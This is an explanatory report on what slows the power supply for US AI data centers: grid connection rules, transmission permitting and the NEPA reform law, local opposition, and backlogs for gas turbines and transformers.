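This would be a very good bargain for an AI company. A 0.25 percent cut is equivalent to a full shutdown for about 22 hours a year. At $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, the lost computing would cost $25 million per gigawatt each year, while waiting an extra year for a connection could cost billions. Many of Meta's own AI data centers already aim to be available only 99 percent of the time, which allows about 88 hours offline a year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

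The estimate is less useful for deciding where to build, because the Duke researchers didn't model transmission lines, and the line to a particular site can be full while the region has power to spare. The room for new load also varies by region. PJM had about 18 GW at the 0.5 percent limit, well below the 30 GW of data center growth it forecast by 2030.

Another weakness of the Duke estimate is that it assumes each region can still safely serve its past peak demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compare each region's dependable supply with its peak demand and required reserve, and they expect the United States as a whole to have no room for ordinary firm connections by 2027. They prefer on-site power to flexible demand, and their employer sells research about on-site power, but PJM's auctions also point to a shortage. The Duke estimate could still be roughly right, because it concerns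 customers that can switch off. But if old plants close or other demand grows, a region may no longer be able to serve its past peak safely, and data centers would have to cut their use more often than the study assumes.

Grid operators also need to know that the cuts will happen. PJM considered compulsory cuts in 2025, but withdrew the proposal after broad opposition and promoted voluntary programs. The Belfer Center points out that planners can't rely on voluntary reductions in an emergency. Uncoordinated reductions can also be dangerous. In July 2024, a group of large data centers in Fairfax County, Virginia, went offline almost simultaneously. Demand fell by about 1.5 GW within minutes, and operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the grid stable. PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected during certain disturbances instead of switching to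 backup power.

SPP has gone further than PJM in offering customers a choice. In June 2026, FERC approved SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load service, a non-firm service for customers that accept interruptions, and it praised SPP's approach in its order to PJM. FERC had already told PJM to create new services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. One of them would let a data center draw interruptible power until the utility finishes the upgrades for firm service, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. These services are too new for anyone to know how much time they save. They may save little, because power plants outside Texas gained almost nothing from non-firm service, and a data center could also accept interruptions and still have to wait for a full study.

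Texas can be stricter because its legislature has authority over both the grid and retail customers. Under Senate Bill 6, utilities must be able to cut off large loads connected after 2025 if ERCOT orders blackouts in an emergency. ERCOT can also order those loads to use their backup generators if they have them. These rules protect other customers during a crisis, but they don't entitle a data center to an earlier connection. Developers who want one are looking to a new ERCOT study process called Batch Zero, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect to help projects that combine a grid connection with their own power plants.

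## Transmission lines, environmental review and local consent

A long transmission line usually takes longer to build than the power plants or data centers that would use it. The Belfer Center puts high-voltage upgrades at 7 to 10 years, and some lines that cross several states have taken twice as long. One line from Wyoming to the Southwest took roughly 15 years just to get its federal permits (Plumer and Diaz, 2026, *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*). In 2024 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that AI companies should generate power on site because of ten-year delays in permitting lines and connecting plants.

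Environmental review of transmission lines takes years, and developers and many politicians blame it for delays. States, landowners, lenders and the military have also held up lines for years. A federal law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, should shorten some of these delays but will have little effect on others.

### Why a line is slower than a plant

A transmission line needs a continuous strip of land hundreds of miles long, whereas a gas plant needs only one site. One gap in the strip makes the rest useless. The developer can't simply move to a friendlier county, as a data center's developer can, and a detour brings in new landowners and sometimes a new review.

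Regulators in each state along the route decide whether a transmission line serves that state's public. A state in the middle would host the towers, though most of the power may go elsewhere. State approval matters because it often makes eminent domain available, the power to take land from unwilling owners in return for compensation, and without it a single landowner can stop a line.

If a transmission line needs approval from four states and has an independent 80 percent chance in each, its chance of getting all four approvals is 41 percent. Lenders know that the developer may spend years on surveys and lawyers before finding out whether all four states will approve.

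The states also have to agree on who pays. PJM shares much of the cost of its largest lines among all its zones. Another approach charges only the companies that use the line. Millar's *New SunZia transmission line is a plus for reliability and affordability* describes a version of this that FERC approved for California's grid operator in 2024. A developer outside the operator's territory finances its own line, then joins the California system and gives the operator control of the line. This avoids disputes over how to split the cost, but it requires a customer willing to pay for the whole line, such as a very large wind farm. No such customer exists for a line that would make the network slightly more reliable for everyone.

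In 2024 FERC issued Order 1920 to try to settle more of these arguments in advance. The order requires grid operators and utilities to plan at least 20 years ahead, to count a standard set of benefits and to work out with the states how to divide the costs. That should produce better lines and fewer disputes over who pays for them. But a line in a regional plan still needs permits in every state on its route.

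### SunZia, from 2006 to 2026

The 550-mile SunZia line carries wind power from New Mexico toward customers in Arizona and California. The line and its 916-turbine, 3.5 GW wind farm cost $11 billion, according to OK Energy Today's *SunZia starts supplying power* (2026). The original developer expected to open the first phase by 2013. Reuters' *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (2026) reports that the project became fully operational in June 2026.

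| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to federal application | 2006 to June 2008 | 2 years |
| First federal review | June 2008 to January 2015 | 6.5 years |
| Approved but not under construction | January 2015 to 2021 | 6 years |
| Second federal review, for a changed route | 2021 to May 2023 | 2 years |
| Construction and testing | 2023 to June 2026 | 3 years |

The two reviews by the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, took about 8.5 of the 20 years. If the bureau had finished the first review in two years and nothing else had changed, SunZia would have opened about four and a half years sooner, still more than 15 years after it was proposed.

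The long gap between approval and construction is harder to explain. The bureau approved the route in January 2015, and the developer signed a 50-year agreement to use the land in September 2016, according to a status report by WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid. The Defense Department and others had raised concerns about the line's path, and the developer applied to change it in 2021, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The Miami Herald lists changes of ownership and major redesigns alongside slow permitting as reasons for the delay. Pattern Energy, which built SunZia, bought the project in 2022 and started construction the next year.

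It's debatable how much of that gap to blame on environmental review. A better first review might have settled the military's objections before 2015, but without any review, the developer might have built the line in the wrong place.

The line crosses Arizona's San Pedro River Valley, an important route for migrating birds. Two tribes and two conservation groups also sued in January 2024 over the valley's cultural sites. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in May 2025. The suit may have cost the developer money, but construction continued throughout and the line opened.

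### Grain Belt Express, still on paper

Invenergy, a Chicago company, wants to build a transmission line about 800 miles long from southwestern Kansas across Missouri and Illinois to just inside Indiana. It would connect the windy plains to the PJM grid, which is short of capacity. Missouri's regulators rejected the line in 2015 and 2017 and approved it in 2019.

Illinois regulators approved their state's portion of the line in 2023. An appeals court reversed the approval in August 2024 (NPR Illinois, *State appeals court tosses proposal for new transmission line in central Illinois*, 2024), and the state's supreme court restored the permit 6–0 in January 2026. The dispute was financial rather than environmental. A 2021 state law required the developer to show that it could finance the line without serious harm to customers, and the courts had to decide whether it had done so, according to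 Northern Public Radio's *State high court rejects challenge to wind-generated transmission line* (2026).

The Energy Department had offered Invenergy a $4.9 billion loan guarantee, and federal law required an environmental review before the department could commit. It published a draft of the review in January 2025 and canceled the guarantee six months later. It then paused the review, partly to give Invenergy time to work out a new permitting strategy, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard. Invenergy told Fortune (2025) that it would go ahead with private finance.

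The Illinois ruling settled only the challenge over financing, so it doesn't remove every obstacle to construction (OK Energy Today's *Illinois Supreme Court Sides With Grain Belt Express Developer* (2026)). The project now costs $11 billion and has been in development for more than a decade, delayed more visibly by state regulators and courts than by federal environmental review. SunZia crossed a lot of federal land, while Grain Belt mostly crosses private farms, so a law that speeds up federal reviews would have helped SunZia much more.

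### What NEPA requires

NEPA, which dates from 1970, applies when a federal agency must decide whether to permit or fund a major project, according to Inside Climate News' *As Congress Takes a New Swing at Bipartisan Permitting Reform*. Letting a transmission line cross federal land is one such decision. A project on private land that needs no federal permit or funding doesn't require NEPA review.

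When several agencies must make decisions about a project, one of them leads the review. It first checks whether the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a category the agency has already exempted. If the project doesn't, and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a relatively short study of whether those effects could be significant. If the agency finds that they couldn't be, the review ends.

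If a project's environmental effects could be significant, the agency has to write an environmental impact statement. It publishes a notice and asks the public and other agencies what to study, a step called scoping. Specialists then compare the project with alternatives, including other routes and not building at all. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, answers them in a final version, and announces its choice in a record of decision. Opponents can then sue, usually by arguing that the agency overlooked an effect or an alternative.

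NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has disclosed the harm. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act, limit the harm a project can do, and agencies often work on the permits those laws require during the NEPA review. A developer who complains of four years of NEPA may therefore have spent part of that time waiting for a wildlife survey that a different law required.

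### How long reviews take and how often opponents sue

Most federal decisions get through environmental review quickly. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported an estimate that agencies handled about 95 percent of their NEPA reviews with categorical exclusions and wrote full environmental impact statements for less than 1 percent. These shares cover everything from trail repairs to interstate highways, so they are a poor guide to large energy projects. A long transmission line across federal land is far more likely to need a full statement.

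The Council on Environmental Quality measured how long agencies took, from the first public notice to the decision, on environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018. The median was 3.5 years, the average was 4.5 years, and a quarter took more than six years. These times predate a 2023 law that set a two-year deadline for such statements, so newer reviews may well be faster. The figures also leave out any work before the notice, which can include surveys and long talks with the agency.

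Slow reviews often have causes outside NEPA. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) analyzed more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and found that delays frequently came from tight budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws. Forest Service decisions mostly concern logging, grazing and recreation rather than power lines, but the same explanations fit SunZia fairly well.

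Opponents often sue over the biggest projects. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 projects with full environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018. Opponents sued over 31 percent of the transmission lines, 38 percent of the wind farms and nearly two-thirds of the solar farms. Chiappa, Nordhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, found that agencies won about 80 percent of 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the disputed review and the end of the appeal.

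As a rough estimate, suppose opponents sue over 31 percent of lines, win a fifth of those cases, and delay the line by two years when they win. The average delay across all lines is then about six weeks. But lenders may withhold money until a case is over, and if every sued developer had to wait 4.2 years for that, the average delay would be about 16 months. The second figure is too high for most lines, because many suits end before an appeal and some developers, like SunZia's, build while the case goes on. Even so, waiting for lenders probably delays lines more than the rulings do. Neither figure includes the time agencies may spend writing longer environmental statements to protect themselves against lawsuits they expect.

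### Delay against harm

Researchers can measure years of delay from published dates, but prevented harm is much harder to measure. When a line is rerouted, there is no record of the damage it would have done on the original route. Agencies also change projects in private before the draft review is published. The greater number of studies on delay therefore doesn't show that reviews accomplish little.

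SunZia offers some evidence for both sides. The line was rerouted after the military objected, which suggests that consulting other agencies can catch real conflicts. Environmental groups and tribes objected for years to a route through the San Pedro Valley, but the line still runs through it. The agencies' 80 percent success rate in court also offers some evidence for both sides. Opponents delay many projects whose reviews were legally adequate, but in about one appeal in five the judges did not side with the agency.

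Texas is the closest comparison without federal review. Its legislature ordered lines to the windy western counties in 2005, and they took about nine years, less than half as long as SunZia, even though the Texas project was a much larger set of lines. But Texas also had a single regulator, spread the costs statewide and had almost no federal land to cross. Each of these could have saved years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of review.

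Data centers may soon provide a better test of how much time developers save without permits and what happens to streams. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reports that many data centers now move quickly through the federal process because a court ruling narrowed the Clean Water Act, and that this is affecting nearby communities. Researchers could compare these sites with similar ones that did need permits.

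Environmental groups accept that delaying a power line can also do harm, because without it older plants keep running and bills rise. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that the Natural Resources Defense Council fought the new permitting law but supported its transmission provisions. The council's own modeling found that these could have modest climate benefits. Several research groups that favored the provisions expected them to cut costs and emissions. The environmental case for review is therefore stronger for a gas pipeline or a mine than for a power line, although the same law covers all of them.

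### A year and a half of changes to the law

Congress had already amended NEPA in 2023. The amendments set the two-year deadline for environmental impact statements and a one-year deadline for environmental assessments, and clarified which decisions need no review. The Business Council for Sustainable Energy notes that they did not change how courts handle lawsuits. They also did little for transmission.

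In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide rules for carrying out NEPA, and agencies wrote their own, generally shorter, procedures. In May of that year, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had ruled that the environmental review didn't adequately examine the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It told courts to defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs, and held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects that come before or after the one it is approving. This should make it harder to challenge a power line's review for ignoring emissions from the plants that supply it.

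The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The bill would have limited environmental reviews to a project's immediate effects and given opponents 150 days to sue. It stalled in the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats were negotiating a wider bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which they announced on September 30, 2026.

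On November 5, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Law360's *Senate Permitting Bill May Sink Beneath Blue Wave* reported that BAAJA's chances had plummeted. Within a week, the Senate had voted 73 to 25 to open debate. The House passed the bill on December 1 by 249 to 176, with most Democrats opposed, and it became law two days later. After years of failed attempts, the process took nine weeks from announcement to signature. Congress moved fast once business groups, unions and clean energy companies wanted the same thing, and competition with China over AI was among supporters' main arguments. BAAJA is a counterexample to the assumption, common among people who expect delays to set the pace of AI growth, that the law will change slowly.

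BAAJA makes several changes that bear on power lines:

| Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|
| Opponents had years to sue | They have 150 days |
| A judge could stop construction over a poor review | A judge can only order the agency to fix the review while construction continues |
| Replacing the wires on an existing line could need a NEPA review | Such projects are exempt |
| Developers had no workable way around a state that didn't decide | They can go to FERC after a year |

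The limit on judges probably matters most to lenders. If a court can't stop construction over a defective review, a lender has less reason to wait for a case to end. Opponents can still sue under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, so lenders still face some risk. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Plumer and Diaz that the bill "pulls the teeth from NEPA". A coalition of 185 groups argued in the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) that weaker reviews would let gas-powered data centers pollute the air and drain local water supplies.

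The exemption for replacing wires may help soonest, because advanced cables can carry much more power on existing towers and the developer needs no new route. St. John cites a 2024 study from the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which estimated that replacing wires widely could make transmission capacity grow four times as fast through 2035. To achieve that, utilities would have to want the cables, find crews to install them, and take some lines out of service during the work.

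The route to FERC is known as backstop siting. Congress first gave the commission this power in 2005, but court rulings in favor of states and landowners left it nearly useless. BAAJA lets a developer turn to FERC if a state has neither approved nor rejected the line after a year. This would help a developer whose application was stalled at the state level, but it would have done little for Grain Belt in Illinois, where regulators approved the line and the delay came afterward in state court.

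The law's supporters told reporters that the changes to federal review could take months off permitting schedules, which is a small saving on a 20-year project. The transmission provisions could save more time, but mainly for lines that developers haven't proposed yet. A line started now would open in 2036 if it took half as long as SunZia.

Faster procedures also don't help a project that the government opposes. The cancellation of Grain Belt's loan guarantee had nothing to do with the speed of its review. A late amendment to the House-passed SPEED Act preserved the administration's ability to delay or cancel offshore wind farms, according to ENR's *House Passes NEPA Review Overhaul* (2025). DiGangi's *Permitting bill heads to Trump’s desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* (2026) reports that Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, has warned the administration against continuing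 a "political vendetta" against solar and wind. The agencies that must meet the new deadlines have also lost at least a fifth of their permitting staff.

### Towns that say no

Most data centers stand on private land and need permission from state and local authorities, so BAAJA gives their developers little direct help. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that opponents expect to go on as before and that the law could intensify the backlash. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. Newly elected governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pauses or new restrictions. New York and Texas had already announced statewide pauses in the summer.

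A developer whose site is under review can expect a decision eventually, and more staff or better software might bring it sooner. Neither would help where a town has already voted for a ban.

Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centers that opponents had helped block or delay in the first half of 2026. These projects represented about $198 billion of planned investment. The tracker compiles cases from public sources such as news reports and legal filings. It includes any project blocked or delayed amid community opposition, so some may also have had other problems, such as a lack of power or a tenant. The count also combines cancellations with delays, which can be short.

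Goldman Sachs counted fewer projects, 86 over ten months, most likely because it defined delay more strictly. Neither its count nor the tracker's can show what share of proposed capacity opponents stopped.

Lawsuits over data centers often rely on state law as well. The Sierra Club is part of a challenge to the gas plants that would power Meta's data center in Louisiana, and one of its attorneys told Liu and colleagues that BAAJA would do nothing to slow such challenges. The nonprofit New Energy Economy is fighting an Oracle project in New Mexico. Pollution is one of the main complaints. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that building all the gas plants now planned for data center sites would raise emissions from American power generation about 10 percent above their 2025 level.

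About three in five Americans told the Pew Research Center in September that they wouldn't want a new data center in their community. Those who might accept one aren't spread evenly, so a developer who can choose among many counties may still find a willing one. But a willing rural county may be farther from high-capacity transmission lines, and then the data center's owner has to win consent for a new line through the counties that didn't want the data center.

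Companies have begun to offer more. Amazon has stopped circulating the nondisclosure agreements that kept many projects secret until late in the process. BAAJA requires large data centers to cover infrastructure costs that other customers might otherwise pay, though the details are still unclear. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to pay for visible benefits such as roads, a school or a better hospital. The average project in Data Center Watch's count would cost about $1.9 billion. One percent of that is $19 million, a large sum for a small town. That could pay for a good ballpark, but it wouldn't reduce turbine noise for the people living nearby.

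## Gas turbines and transformers: how fast can the factories expand?

A developer with permits, a grid connection and local support can still wait years for equipment. In December 2025, GE Vernova's order book for gas turbines stretched into 2029, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that by July 2026 the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Waiting those seven months to order probably delayed a buyer's delivery by about two years.

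Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage, also take years to arrive. Manufacturers are expanding their turbine and transformer factories, and AI companies could afford to pay them to expand faster. Whether that would work depends on what is limiting the expansion.

### Why turbines are slow to make

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot gases to spin a shaft. In the largest models these gases reach roughly 1,600°C, above the melting point of the metal blades in their path. The blades don't melt because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields the outside.

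Foundry workers make such a blade by molding wax around a ceramic core shaped like the channels. They coat the wax with more ceramic, melt the wax out and pour a nickel alloy into the space it leaves. For the most demanding blades, they cool the metal slowly from one end so that it solidifies as a single crystal, which resists stretching at high temperatures. Then they dissolve the core and inspect the blade for hidden flaws, since a small mistake at any step can ruin it.

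Few foundries can cast turbine blades well, and two of the largest, Howmet and Precision Castparts, also supply jet engine makers. Existing power plants need replacement blades every few years. A company building more turbines therefore competes with both groups for castings. The disks that hold the blades begin as very large forgings, which only a few presses in the world can make.

Extra assembly space is of little use without more parts to assemble. If a turbine maker doubled its assembly lines but its foundries could cast only 20 percent more blades, it could finish only 20 percent more turbines.

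Three firms, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, dominate the market for large gas turbines. A turbine has to run for decades, and lenders prefer a model with a long operating record, so a new manufacturer has trouble winning its first orders.

### What the makers have sold

In mid-2026 GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract, Siemens Energy had 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of its largest turbines, according to Jaffe (2026), who covers energy for the training company EUCI. The total of 220 GW is approximate because the companies don't all count the same things. Epoch AI had expected GE Vernova and Siemens Energy to build a little over 200 GW by 2030, and their contracts already totaled 185 GW.

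GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog of 116 GW consists of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). A reservation is a place in the production schedule that a customer can buy before committing to the whole turbine. Nine months earlier, GE Vernova (2025) had reported a combined 62 GW of orders and reservations. In the second quarter of 2026, it signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW.

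GE Vernova's turbine orders slowed in the autumn, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). By then the company had signed 52 GW of turbine agreements in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). It signed 20 GW of that in the second quarter and, judging by the growth of its backlog, slightly more in the first. That leaves roughly 10 GW for the third quarter, about half as much as in each of the previous two quarters.

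Even 10 GW a quarter is 40 GW a year, about twice what GE Vernova can build. The company also raised its forecast of how much it will have under contract at the end of 2026, from at least 125 GW to at least 130 GW.

The slowdown could mean that demand is weakening or that buyers dislike the terms. A customer signing now gets a turbine in the next decade and pays a lot more for it. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 percent higher than in 2025. If customers are leaving because of the price and the delivery date, turbines are still as scarce as before. Orders over the next few quarters should help show which explanation is right, particularly if the company stops raising prices.

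### When a new customer's turn would come

GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The table shows when it would finish its existing orders if it builds 20 GW a year through 2027, 24 GW a year in 2028 and 2029, and 30 GW a year from 2030.

| Orders to complete | Yearly output | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| 116 GW, from mid-2026 | 20 GW throughout | Spring 2032 |
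| 116 GW, from mid-2026 | Planned expansion | Spring 2031 |
| 91 GW, if 40 percent of reservations lapse | Planned expansion | Mid-2030 |
| 53 GW, if all reservations lapse | Planned expansion | End of 2028 |
| 130 GW, from the end of 2026 | Planned expansion | Early 2032 |

The second row matches the 2031 deliveries that GE Vernova was offering in July. The company's expansion shortens a new customer's wait by about a year compared with staying at 20 GW a year. But customers are still signing contracts faster than the company can build, so by the end of 2026 a new customer would wait about five years, a few months longer than in the middle of the year.

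Deliveries don't follow a single queue, because some customers ask for later dates when their sites won't be ready, and smaller turbines come from separate production lines. A bigger reason for caution is that only 3 GW shipped in the second quarter, a rate of 12 GW a year. At that rate, the 116 GW would take almost ten years, though shipments vary a lot between quarters, so this may mean little.

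Raising annual output from 20 GW to 30 GW in four years means growing by about 11 percent a year. If orders also settled at 30 GW a year, the backlog would stay at 130 GW and new customers would still wait more than four years, although the world would get 50 percent more turbine capacity each year than at the 20 GW rate. If American buyers took 40 percent, the share that Epoch AI assumed, they would get 12 GW from GE Vernova in 2030. American AI data centers alone need to add an average of 9 GW a year to reach the 50 GW projected for 2030, and all other American customers have to draw on the same supply of turbines.

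### Why the makers are cautious

GE Vernova is expanding mainly inside the factories it already has. It had installed about 325 new machines by mid-2026 and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year. Energy Central reported that the company was dividing the new capacity between France and South Carolina. Re-equipping an existing factory is quicker than building a new one, and it leaves the company with less to close if demand falls.

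Demand for gas turbines has fallen before. The American boom in gas plants at the start of the century ended abruptly, and turbine makers struggled again in the 2010s. In December 2017, General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. It wrote off about $22 billion in 2018, largely because it had overpaid for the power business of the French company Alstom. Siemens also cut thousands of jobs. Some of the managers now deciding how much to expand probably had to carry out those cuts.

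AI demand could also fall short of manufacturers' expectations. Data center operators make up about 20 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers. Many utilities are also ordering turbines because they expect data centers to buy the power, so a fall in AI spending would affect more than a fifth of customers. American utilities have already lowered some of their forecasts this autumn.

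The manufacturers have plenty of money. GE Vernova had $13.1 billion in cash at the end of June. In October it doubled its share buyback (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*) and agreed to spend $9 billion on another company. Siemens Energy nearly doubled its free cash flow before tax to €8.8 billion in its 2026 financial year and announced a further buyback of up to €9 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

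A company that returns this much cash to shareholders during a shortage either doubts that more factories would be profitable or can't buy what the factories need. If GE Vernova is worried about demand after 2030, an AI company could remove that worry by promising to pay for a fixed number of turbines every year, whether or not it took them. If GE Vernova can't get enough blades, the AI company would have to make that promise to a foundry instead, and the foundry would need time to train workers and get its parts approved.

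Such a promise would have to last much longer than AI companies usually plan for. A company that wants turbines for a campus in 2029 has little use for turbines in 2038, but a new factory would need orders in both years.

Scarcity also gives makers less reason to hurry. Suppose a firm sells 20 GW a year at a profit of $200 per kilowatt, or $4 billion. If it expands to 30 GW and the extra supply cuts profit to $120 per kilowatt, it earns only $3.6 billion and must also pay for the expansion. It would still expand if it expected a rival to take the sales otherwise. With three dominant firms, each has some reason to wait to see what the others do.

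Maintenance income, however, gives manufacturers a reason to expand. A turbine sold today brings maintenance work for decades, so a manufacturer can accept a thinner profit on the machine itself. GE Vernova's backlog in October was $104 billion of equipment and $93 billion of services across all its businesses. Strazik also denies that 2026 is the peak and says the industry is in the early stages of an investment "super cycle". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his company's plan to raise output by half suggests that he believes much of it.

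### Which reservations are real

Like the connection queue, the 63 GW of reservations may include capacity that developers will never use. A developer who isn't sure of getting a site or a customer may still pay for a slot, because losing the deposit costs less than joining the back of the line later. Some developers may also hold slots with two manufacturers. If developers dropped 40 percent of the reserved capacity, roughly the share they have historically withdrawn from the grid queue after signing a connection agreement, a new buyer's turn would come about nine months sooner.

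Many reservations become orders. GE Vernova's customers converted 10 GW in the second quarter, and at that pace they would convert all 63 GW in about 19 months. These conversions are better evidence of real demand than the growth of the total. But the customers who convert first probably have the most advanced projects, so the pace may fall.

Customers with stalled projects can try to resell their turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues found that some turbines have begun to appear on a secondary market. Resale doesn't speed up manufacturing, but it can increase the supply of power by moving a turbine that would have sat in a warehouse for two years to a site that is ready for it. Resale brings no such gain if the seller was also ready to install the turbine.

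Easy resale gives people who don't intend to build a power plant a reason to reserve turbines. When prices rise by half in a year, anyone who secured a production slot at the old price can sell it for a profit. Manufacturers can discourage such speculation by demanding larger payments or restricting transfers, but if they restrict transfers too tightly, turbines stay with owners who can't use them.

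If many turbine slots suddenly came up for sale, that would be one of the earliest signs that the shortage was ending. It would mean that developers had begun to doubt their projects, and manufacturers would have even less reason to build factories.

### Other sources of turbines

Some buyers avoid the three large firms. ServerNews reported that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the United States. A newcomer can therefore help a lot, but it needs years to enter the market. Doosan spent about six years developing its first large turbine, which it completed in 2019, well before anyone was buying turbines for AI. At the same pace, a company that started today would finish in the early 2030s and would still have to find castings.

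Buyers can also avoid the wait by choosing smaller turbines. GE Vernova took orders in the second quarter for 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 aeroderivative ones, which are adapted from jet engines. Aeroderivative turbines are quicker to install, but a large site needs dozens of them, and they usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large plant that captures its waste heat.

Refurbishment also adds some supply. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds the cores of retired airliner engines into 48 MW generators. The number of suitable old engines limits this business, and airlines want many of the same parts. Owners of existing power plants can also raise a turbine's output by fitting better blades. This requires no new site and often no larger grid connection. These upgrades use the same scarce castings as new turbines, but they may add more power per blade because the rest of the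 plant already exists.

Reciprocating engines and fuel cells come from different factories, which gives developers some relief. These alternatives can help without replacing the big three. If they took 10 GW a year of orders from GE Vernova, its signings would fall from the third-quarter pace to about 30 GW a year, close to what it plans to build in 2030.

### Why transformers are slow to make

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost as heat. A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage as power leaves the plant, and other transformers lower it in stages on the way to the customer. A large data center needs several big transformers where it connects to the transmission line and many smaller ones inside the site.

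A large transformer is difficult to build, even though it has almost no moving parts. Engineers first design it for the buyer's voltages, safety rules and available space. Workers then stack the core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals let a magnetic field pass through with little loss. Cleveland-Cliffs has been the only American company making this steel in the United States.

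Skilled workers wind insulated copper around the core sections, much of it by hand. They dry the insulation in an oven because moisture could cause a short circuit. Then they lower the windings into a steel tank and fill it with oil. Finally, they test the transformer at voltages well above normal. If it fails, they may have to take it apart and wind it again. The largest units weigh hundreds of tons and need special rail cars or trailers to reach the site.

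Custom designs slow transformer production because engineers have to draw each one and wait for the customer to approve it. A factory that makes identical transformers can prepare its materials in advance and teach new workers a single pattern.

### How large is the shortage?

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has measured the American shortage in the most detail. The table gives its 2025 figures, as reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

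| | Power transformers | Generator step-up units | Distribution transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand since 2019 | 119% | 274% | 34% |
| Price increase since 2019 | 77% | 45% | Up to 95% |
| Average lead time, second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | 144 weeks | – |
| Estimated shortfall in 2025 | 30% | – | 10% |

Lead times average about two and a half years for a power transformer and almost three for a generator unit. A developer planning a multi-gigawatt site may wait longer, since Horton reports lead times of five years or more for its custom units.

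A 30 percent shortfall means that manufacturers and importers could supply 70 of every 100 units that buyers wanted. They would have to raise supply by 43 percent to meet that year's demand. If demand kept growing by about 14 percent a year, as it had over the previous six years, supply would have to roughly double in three years to catch up.

The shortfall should also lengthen lead times by about five months a year. If surveys from 2026 onward show steady or falling waits, either the shortfall has become much smaller or some buyers have stopped ordering.

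Buyers' fear of the shortage can make it look worse. Power Magazine describes utilities ordering transformers earlier to get ahead of their competitors. If every utility that used to order two years ahead switched to ordering three years ahead, factories would receive two years of orders in one year, even though the country needed no more transformers than before. Orders would then fall back, and a manufacturer that had built a factory to serve the peak would be left with unused capacity.

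Some of the demand, however, is hard to postpone. More than half of American distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve streets and buildings, have passed their expected service life. Utilities can keep many running longer, but some will fail, and every replacement competes with a new customer's order.

Other electrical equipment is also scarce. Switchgear, which disconnects circuits for safety or repairs, took an average of 44 weeks to arrive in mid-2025. For most projects this adds no delay, because the transformer takes even longer. But a developer who got a transformer in 12 months would save less time than expected if a circuit breaker arrived late.

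### New factories and tariffs

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer factories since 2023. Hitachi Energy accounts for more than half of that, including $457 million for a plant in South Boston, Virginia, that should be the country's largest for big power transformers by 2028. Siemens Energy expects to begin production at its first American plant for large transformers, in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. Eaton is spending $340 million on a South Carolina factory that should also open in 2027.

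Hitachi Energy grew out of the ABB business that closed transformer plants after the previous boom. Its decision to lead the current expansion suggests that at least one manufacturer once hurt by overcapacity now expects demand to last.

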